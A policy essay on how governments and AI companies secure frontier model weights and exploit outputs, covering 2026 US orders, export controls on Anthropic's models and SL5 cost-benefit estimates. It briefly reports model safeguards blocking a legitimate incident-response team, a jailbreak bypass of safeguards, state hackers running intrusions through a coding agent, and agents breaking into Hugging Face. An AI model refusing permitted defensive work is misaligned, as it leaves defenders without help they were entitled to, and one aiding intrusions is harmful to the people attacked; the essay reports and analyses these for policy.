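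Vetting for these models is much lighter than for a government clearance. Anthropic checks an individual's identity in a couple of days and relies on organisations to screen their own staff. Requiring clearances would shut out most foreign defenders, who also need to repair their systems. The lighter check seems reasonable for confirming flaws in one's own software. It is harder to defend for writing exploits against widely used products, because a single dishonest user could do great harm.

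An exploit that Mythos writes is an ordinary file with no real equivalent of a classification marking. If an approved tester emails it to a colleague, nothing in the file shows where it came from or who may have it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see where it goes.

Nobody seems to have published a developed proposal to treat exploits written by commercial models as controlled information. The companies' published plans focus on who may use a model and what it will answer. US classification rules would not normally cover these exploits.

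An AI company could borrow useful safeguards from classified systems without adopting the classification system itself. It could require its highest-tier customers to encrypt working exploits for unpatched flaws, label them, record who opens them and delete them when they are no longer needed. These safeguards would have addressed some of the weaknesses behind the 2016 theft of the CIA's hacking tools.

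The rules would have to allow quick sharing with the people who can fix the software, some of whom are unpaid volunteers in other countries. For the most dangerous exploits, the rules should stay in force after the patch appears, since many organisations take weeks to install it. They should not last for years, because that would make it harder for defenders to learn from old attacks and would protect little once most users had updated.

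## What has the US government asked for or ordered?

In 2026 the US government mostly asked AI companies to cooperate on security. In June it issued the only legal order that led a company to withdraw its models. The order addressed who could use the models but did not specify how the company should store their weights.

| Date (2026) | Step | Whom it binds | Hosting | Users | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
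| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Protection for models that agencies test before release | Early users chosen jointly by companies and the government | A clearinghouse for software flaws |
| 5 June | National security memorandum | Federal agencies | Secure computing sites; help for willing companies | Faster adoption by agencies | Help against distillation |
| 12–30 June | Export-control directive | Anthropic | Nothing | No foreign nationals without a licence | Nothing directly |
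| 4 August | Unpublished testing framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | High-security storage and access logs during review | Limits on employees' access | Nothing reported |
| 3 December (reported) | Request about cryptography research | No legal order reported | Nothing reported | Research limited to a small team | Pause on new findings |

The White House had already intervened informally that spring. It rejected Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power.

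### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

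Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers. But because the benchmark is secret, the public cannot check whether two equally capable models get the same treatment.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Under this framework, the government could have tested Mythos Preview before the first Glasswing partners received it.

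The framework's main security condition is that the company provides this early access to the model subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order doesn't specify a security level or set requirements for the copies of the weights that a company keeps for its own research or its customers.

One clause says that nothing in the section on frontier models allows the government to require a licence or approval before a company develops or releases a model. The clause does not remove agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

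The order also requires CISA to help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

For outputs, the order created a voluntary clearinghouse, run by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. It coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms the flaws found and helps distribute patches. This could keep companies from duplicating work and get urgent repairs done first. It could also create another collection of unpatched flaws for spies to target, and the order includes no specific rules for protecting it.

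### The June memorandum

Three days later, on 5 June, the administration issued a memorandum on how national-security agencies should use AI. The date comes from the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains more about hosting than the executive order does, but its requirements apply to agencies.

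By early September, the agencies had to plan for more computing power, including AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements". They had a practical reason to want such sites, since the Pentagon and intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money to build facilities for the newest chips, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May. They ran most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud networks.

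The memorandum also gave agencies until about 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, attack a company's systems in joint exercises and improve the security of its data centres. It could also support security research that companies cannot do alone. Nevo, Gekker and colleagues have recommended much the same kinds of help. Staff vetting, which is hard for a company to do alone, could matter most. But a company can decline the help, and the agencies can provide only what their budgets allow.

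By the same October deadline, agencies had to submit a strategy with baseline practices for AI security. Those practices are for the "national security enterprise", meaning the military, intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national-security role. They would not automatically apply to a commercial data centre that serves the public.

On outputs, the memorandum calls for help against malicious distillation. On users, it directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also calls for contracts that prevent companies from disabling or significantly changing a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

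Under such a contract, a company could not freely close a military customer's account or tighten a classifier when it suspected misuse, so the government would largely have to police itself.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

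The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs an export licence. The department has regularly sent such letters about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

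In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. The requirement therefore also applied to foreign persons inside the US and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that a ban covering those employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

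Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and shut off both models for everyone, because it could not sort its users by nationality. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass found by Amazon's researchers was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called it grave. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable 5, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export order was a last resort. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent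 process set out in law.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which partly lifted the restriction. It let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

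The public version, Fable 5, stayed blocked even though it had stronger safeguards. One possible reason is that the government could approve Mythos users one by one, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depended on the safeguards the government was worried about. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, saw the decision as a sign that officials remained wary of a broad release.

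On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, as the administration had requested. Nobody reported a licence requirement. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not ideal. After what had happened to Anthropic, a request may have been enough to get a similar result.

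The Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

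Anthropic also publicly committed to giving the government early access to models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It said it would share serious jailbreaks quickly and take part in the new clearinghouse. Nearly all of these commitments concern the use of the models. The exception is a promise to work towards a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation, which could eventually cover weights.

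### Is using a model an export?

The dispute left open whether American export law applies to an AI model, which depends on what the user receives. The law clearly covers goods, software and technical information that someone sends abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the US releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, and treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

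Rozenshtein calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also says that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. But a customer who uses a model through an API never receives the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and almost none of its customers. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have put some weights on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it.

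Export controls are much harder to apply to remote access. The Commerce Department's export bureau said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

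The department could answer that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The comparison is imperfect because distillation has apparently worked on an industrial scale. But distillation requires a large number of answers, and the June letter barred foreign users from asking even one question. Limits on bulk use would have addressed the concern about distillation better.

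A third theory is that export rules cover some model outputs. The rules define technology partly as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes outputs such as those that would help with a cyberattack. If a court agreed, the department might be able to restrict the export of certain exploits without restricting the whole model. This comes closer to treating exploits as controlled information than anything else the government did in June, although it would restrict only transfers to foreigners.

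The theory does not fit the letter well. The letter named the two models, not any kind of output, and did not identify the controlled items that the models' outputs might help someone develop.

The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers the risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for the second concern, but it found no precedent for using that power to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Anthropic might also have argued that the rules exempt software already widely available.

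Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which may make a ruling on these questions less likely. Members of Congress had written to the department on 18 June, calling the order a significant new application of export powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

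Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review considers it novel and uncertain. The critics have the better argument on remote access, because the department's earlier opinions and the pending bill both support them. The government has a much stronger case for controlling the transfer of weights, but those controls would do little about foreign customers. The June order therefore relied on the government's weaker authority, over remote access.

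### The August framework

On 4 August, White House staff met with companies to go through the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The public knows about it mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that, during the 30-day review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees. These are the government's most direct known requests to AI companies about hosting models. They resemble some of RAND's measures for SL3, but the reports mention no RAND level or government accreditation.

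It is not clear whose employees the limit covers, or whether an agency receives a copy of the weights or uses the model on the company's machines. How much protection the limit offers would depend on these details. If the agency receives a copy, the weights could be stolen from the agency as well as from the company. If it uses the company's machines, it has to send its test questions there, and some of those may be classified.

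The timing of the review also limits the benefit. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. By then a company may have had the weights for months, and a thief could have copied them before the review began. After release, the company may need to spread the same weights across many data centres. Strict storage for 30 days would help against a spy who wanted the model before anyone else had it, but a spy who was willing to wait could try to steal it after release.

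The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national-security risks. It doesn't clearly define which abilities are state-of-the-art or which risks count. The executive order had based the label on a classified threshold for cyber ability, so the two definitions may not match. Each review would involve several officials rather than a single office.

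The framework excludes open models and reportedly cannot be used to restrict them after release. Requiring secure storage for weights that anyone can download would make little sense. But the exclusion also means that a company could publish the weights of a model with dangerous cyber skills without this review.

### The government's own access

Agencies also want these models for their own work, and some got them much sooner than others. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract dispute.

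CISA did not have the model at that point, though Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos Preview could do, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA got full access in about the second week of June but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). A signals-intelligence agency therefore had the model at least seven weeks before CISA, the main civilian defender.

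Parts of the NSA then lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of the export order. The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic had shut the model off for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* relied on two anonymous sources, one of whom said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, which carry out authorised test attacks, had lost access because their permission to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing.

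The same official disputed Senator Warner's claim about the NSA's classified systems, saying Warner had misunderstood the agency's director and that the work was a red-team test of internal networks. This adds to the doubts about the claim, but the official was anonymous too, and the NSA has not published the results.

By August the NSA wanted much wider access. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. The agency now helps decide which models are dangerous enough for special treatment and also wants to use the most capable ones itself, two roles that could conflict.

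### Does any law require a named security level?

None of these federal measures requires a company to protect its model weights at a named level, such as RAND's SL3 or SL4 or the Defense Department's IL6. The executive order calls for "appropriate" protection during government testing, and the memorandum's baseline practices apply to agencies. The August framework is voluntary. The export order contained no storage rules and is no longer in force. The rules for classified networks do not cover copies of the weights in a company's commercial data centres.

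California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with weights more directly. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Each company chooses how strong that protection should be. New York's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach.

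The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on, but does not define that level with a scale such as RAND's. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act.

Companies that sign the code must state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers without state backing and any others the company expects, so a company that expects foreign intelligence services to target its models would have to plan for them. The code also lists specific protections for unreleased weights, but it does not require SL3, SL4 or any other RAND level.

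The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, deals with users and would not set a standard for protecting model weights. Other proposals might set one, but no bill is binding until it becomes law.

### The cryptography request

The latest dispute concerns discoveries about encryption, which protects online banking, military messages and much else. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency reportedly also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

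The request had come some weeks earlier. The Financial Times reported that unpublished breakthroughs at both companies had prompted the NSA's concern. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major form of encryption such as RSA, which protects much of the internet's traffic. According to Faisal, nobody had broken RSA-2048, the version in common use.

Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

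The companies had responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They had told the government about the weaknesses they found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

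Like an exploit, a new way to break encryption can be used without the model that found it. But no single company can patch the weakness, because millions of products may use the same encryption method. The attack might therefore have to stay secret for years while organisations replace that method.

The companies' restrictions on their findings resemble the need-to-know rule for classified information, but the companies set these restrictions themselves. If the small team that the NSA reportedly wanted worked under a government contract, officials might be able to classify its results. The companies would then have to protect those results under government rules, even if the model that produced them stayed in a commercial data centre.

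## Does exploit-writing ability justify government-grade security?

No American law requires a company to protect a model's weights at a named security level. The case for demanding government-grade security because a model can write exploits depends on five claims:

1. Stolen weights would give an attacker a large advantage that lasts.
2. Capable states will try to steal them.
3. Commercial security would not stop those states.
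4. Government-grade security would.
5. The gain would outweigh the cost in speed, in access for defenders and in concentrated power.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. That can still justify action, since people insure their homes against much less likely losses, but the cost of the security then matters a great deal.

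The main advocates of SL5 make a narrower case than moving today's models to it. Thiergart and colleagues want companies, mainly those close to automating AI research, to have the option of SL5. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's plan, recommends developing the tools now but not necessarily deploying them all at once. This position is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing in advance how long a stolen model would stay valuable.

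### Would stolen weights give a lasting advantage?

Gekker and colleagues warn that a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to be careful.

A state would bring its own specialists too. In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie expect Mythos Preview to be weaker on software unlike its training data, such as industrial controls and medical devices. But they warn that the model may succeed there for an attacker who knows the field.

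The usual objection is that open-weight models will soon catch up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren describes a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and the models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren thinks an open-weight model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same job.

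AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month gap in cyber ability supports this view. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the gap in general ability has been about six months for several years. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that an open model nearly matches Mythos at finding flaws, though it advises scepticism about the exact figures.

The ability to write exploits seems to spread more slowly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and the US government's CAISI in July. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. But it did not run its own code, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

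Kimi K3 did better at carrying out a whole intrusion, finishing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show roughly what a thief with the weights could do. The results suggest that the diffusion objection is weakest for exploit writing, the skill at issue here.

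Patches also shrink a thief's advantage, because defenders with similar models will find and fix many of the same flaws. But a few months may be enough for serious harm. A state could break into many systems and leave hidden ways back in. A later patch would not remove an intruder already inside, so the state might keep its access for years after other models had caught up.

How much a thief gains from stealing a model also depends on what else the thief could use. The states best able to steal weights already have skilled exploit writers, and China has strong AI companies as well. A criminal gang would gain more from Mythos 5 but is much less likely to be able to steal it.

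### The lesson of the encryption controls

Critics of restrictions on AI often point to the 1990s, when the US classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software while companies lobbied against the rules. The government had largely abandoned the restrictions by 2000.

Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, applies the same lesson to RAND's 2024 report and adds the history of Unix. AT&T licensed the operating system's source code to universities under strict terms that people largely ignored, and Linux, a free alternative, eventually made the secrecy irrelevant. Muffett thinks AI developers should publish freely and stay ahead by innovating.

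The critics have a more recent example in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Lawfare has published a broader argument that it is a fallacy to think the US can stay ahead by denying rivals its best models.

These cases are good evidence that a government can't recall software once many people have it, but weaker evidence about a file that no outsider has. AT&T handed out the Unix code, and researchers published encryption methods that any competent programmer could turn into a working product. Someone who knows how Mythos 5 works would still have to train an equivalent, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

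Hardware requirements also slow the spread. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, so most users will reach such a model through a cloud company, which can keep logs and limit use. Smaller models can need much less hardware, and Muffett points to people running one with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints even after developers publish the weights and lose control of them.

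The June export order limited who could buy a service, while hosting security prevents the model's weights from being copied, so one can fail while the other works. Woodward and Rogoyski, who fear that allies will lose access, point out that even if restriction fails in the end, "it fails slowly". Slow failure is bad for allies, but it supports protecting weights from adversaries, since delaying an adversary by months or years is valuable.

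### Would states try to steal them?

Stealing a model could cost less than building an equivalent one. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about $1 billion, and he expects training a leading model to cost more than that before long.

States have easier options than stealing a model, however. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, through ordinary commercial accounts, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic linked the group to the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. A state can also distil a closed model or wait for an open one.

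But Anthropic noticed the spying, so a state has good reason to want its own copy of the weights. If it ran the model on its own machines, it could search for flaws without revealing its targets to an American company.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money. A country short of AI chips couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, and few other countries would want to buy the weights. Publishing the model would also risk exposing the theft, because its developer could have trained it to respond in a recognisable way to a secret phrase.

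Banerjee thinks the model most worth stealing is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. If such a model made a company's research five times as fast, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research as much. A state might well try to steal a model that can only write exploits, but it would probably use its best people and methods to steal one that can also do research.

### Would commercial security fail?

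This is the least disputed of the five claims, since Anthropic itself says its protections are not meant to stop determined states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly that level. Both judgements were made from outside the companies, without inspections. If both are right, security has improved since 2024, but none of the companies has reached the levels meant to stop states.

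Commercial security can sometimes protect very valuable secrets. Brundage gives the example of the private keys that secure websites use. Some of these keys would be worth billions to a thief. Companies routinely keep such keys safe while billions of people rely on them.

Those keys are small enough to keep in sealed devices, but nobody yet sells such devices for large models. Commercial security therefore falls short partly because the hardware doesn't exist, and getting a government certificate wouldn't change that.

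### Would government-grade security work?

Classified systems have leaked repeatedly, mostly through people who already had access. Outsiders have also breached government systems. Brundage notes that Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and that Israel and the US sabotaged Iran's heavily protected Natanz enrichment plant.

Some people conclude that nobody can protect an AI system from a top intelligence agency, a view Brundage calls "security doomer". In one online debate, a former security professional argued that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in daily use from an OC5 operation for two years. The critic also predicted that companies would reject the necessary isolation, build something weaker and call it equivalent.

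Brundage replies that security only has to make stealing the weights much more expensive than training a similar model. Weights suit this approach because they are very large and few people need direct access to them. Brundage also points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons both ready for use and safe from theft. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a public model answers requests all day and a thief can copy its weights without removing the original.

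Even advocates of SL5 say only that it "could plausibly thwart" the strongest operations, so the claim that government-grade security would stop a state is too strong. It would probably make a theft slower and more expensive. Whether that is enough depends on how long the company has to keep the model from being stolen.

### The cost in speed

Brundage thinks no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of AI model. A company acting alone therefore couldn't sustain a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival.

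The slowdown could be smaller. A developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped Israeli military network describes the work as annoying but doable. They recommend starting early, while companies still have time to experiment with arrangements such as secure offices near employees' homes.

Better security might also speed up the race between countries. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would have much commercial or military reason to train one. Better security could instead reduce racing, because a leader that expects its model to be stolen has less reason to slow down for safety. Neither post offers evidence about which effect is stronger.

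### Access for defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried commercial American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands and exploits. The team then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours instead of days. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) uses the case to argue for giving verified defenders better access.

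Ondrejka, an executive at a company that sells AI software to military commands, acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules. Ondrejka also concedes that verified access leaves much of the danger in place, since intruders steal credentials and insiders can misuse a model.

The safeguards caused the obstacle at Hugging Face. Stricter protection of the weights would not have caused it, because a company can guard its weights closely and still give an incident responder a less restricted model. Full SL5, however, would cut off ordinary customers, including defenders, because of its air gap.

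Schneier's essay argues that fifty companies cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community, and it calls for structured access for specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial controls. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and other companies similarly argued in July that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

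Money spent on guarding models may also leave less for repairing the software they attack. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues for prioritizing those repairs and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. Faster patching would help against every attacker, including those using open models. The essay accepts, however, that temporarily restricting Mythos Preview may have been right because it was the first model of its kind.

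### Concentrated power and secret rules

Few companies could afford data centres built to SL5. If the government required that level for advanced models, smaller developers might have to leave the market or rent space from a larger competitor. If the government owned the sites, officials would gain great influence over who could train and use the strongest models.

The Stimson essay makes a related complaint that limits on access let a few companies and agencies decide who benefits from AI. It also warns that officials could use safety measures to punish companies they dislike. That worry is reasonable, since the June order came only months after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

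Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. The White House has not published its August framework for testing models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) collected objections from people with very different politics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, said a rulebook that only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the rules are already becoming too burdensome, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge.

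The government has good reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact tests a model must pass or the layout of a secure site. It has much less reason to hide which kinds of models need protection, who decides and how a company can appeal, because publishing those rules would help an attacker very little.

### Allied countries

The June order cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Nearly every other country depends on American or Chinese models, and a defender who loses access may still face attackers using open models or stolen accounts.

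Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The US used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the US, while Russia revived its system and China built another. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars. If the US government controlled the hosting of the best American models, it could push its allies to use Chinese models or pay for their own.

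Most countries can't afford to train a leading model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training such models draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that allies negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions, and keep open-weight models on their own machines as a fallback. They also want AI companies to build ways for allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators to keep their access when a government restricts it for everyone else.

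An allied hospital can use a model hosted under strict security in the US without having its weights. But the hospital has to trust that its access will last, and tighter security at the data centre won't give it that assurance.

### Six months ahead or three years ahead

Suppose one exploit-writing model is six months ahead of the best open model and another is three years ahead. A thief who steals either gets an advantage only for the rest of that lead. The average loss, counting the cases in which no theft happens, is roughly:

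expected months of advantage ≈ ½ × monthly chance of theft × (lead in months)²

The lead counts twice because a longer lead gives the thief more time to succeed and makes the effects of each theft last longer. This approximation works best when theft is unlikely, so the table uses an exact version. For illustration, the table assumes a 20% annual chance of theft under commercial security and 2% under SL5.

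| | Six months ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Thief's expected advantage under commercial security | 0.3 months | 9.8 months |
| Thief's expected advantage under SL5 | 0.03 months | 1.1 months |
| Advantage that SL5 prevents | 0.3 months | 8.7 months |
| Lead left if SL5 takes six months to activate | None | 30 months |
| Time for rivals to catch up if SL5 halves the company's speed | 1 year | 6 years |

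In this example, SL5 prevents about 30 times as much loss for the model with the longer lead. The first three rows assume SL5 is running from the start. If a company began switching to SL5 only after finishing the model with the six-month lead, open models would have caught up by the time SL5 was ready, even if the task force met its six-month target for activation.

The table probably understates the difference, because a longer lead also means a more dangerous model. At the pace AISI estimated in February, a model with a six-month lead could complete cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long, and one with a three-year lead could complete tasks about 200 times as long. The second figure is not a reliable forecast, but a model that far ahead would be a much more attractive target for theft.

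SL5 is hard to justify for exploit writing alone if the lead is only six months. Cheaper measures, such as egress limits and faster patching, would probably do more good for the money. The case for SL5 is strong if the lead is three years, although the company would then have to resist a determined state for much longer.

The measured gap in cyber ability between open and closed models is much closer to six months than to three years, but it could grow. Blocking distillation might slow the companies that publish open models, which would make the best closed weights more valuable to steal. Secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a company that waited for a long lead before starting would be too late.

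### Intermediate proposals

Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights and leave most algorithmic secrets less protected, because people carry those secrets in their heads. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of the data centre. Devices at both ends of every cable would let through only certain kinds of requests and answers, up to a daily limit. Customers would still use the model over the internet, and the company could tighten the rules for its most sensitive models. To keep costs down, Brundage wants governments and charities to fund secure chips and shared designs for safe APIs.

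A daily limit on outgoing data suits an exploit-writing model with many customers much better than an air gap does. The company could combine the limit with screened public access and a less restricted service for verified defenders, including those in allied countries. The limit's main weakness is that it does little for a very busy service unless the company also checks the model's answers for hidden data.

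The level of protection could also fall as rivals catch up. *After Mythos*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends security in proportion to the risk to national security, and that risk declines once anyone can download an equivalent model. A company could agree with AISI or CAISI on a test that a downloadable model must pass before the rules are loosened. If the test had been running code of the model's choice on ExploitBench, strict protection would have stayed in place in July, because Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41.

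However, the same weights give a model many skills. An open model might match Mythos 5 at writing exploits but remain far behind it in biology or AI research, and the company would still have good reason to guard Mythos 5's weights. Any test for relaxing protection should therefore cover every skill that justified the protection.

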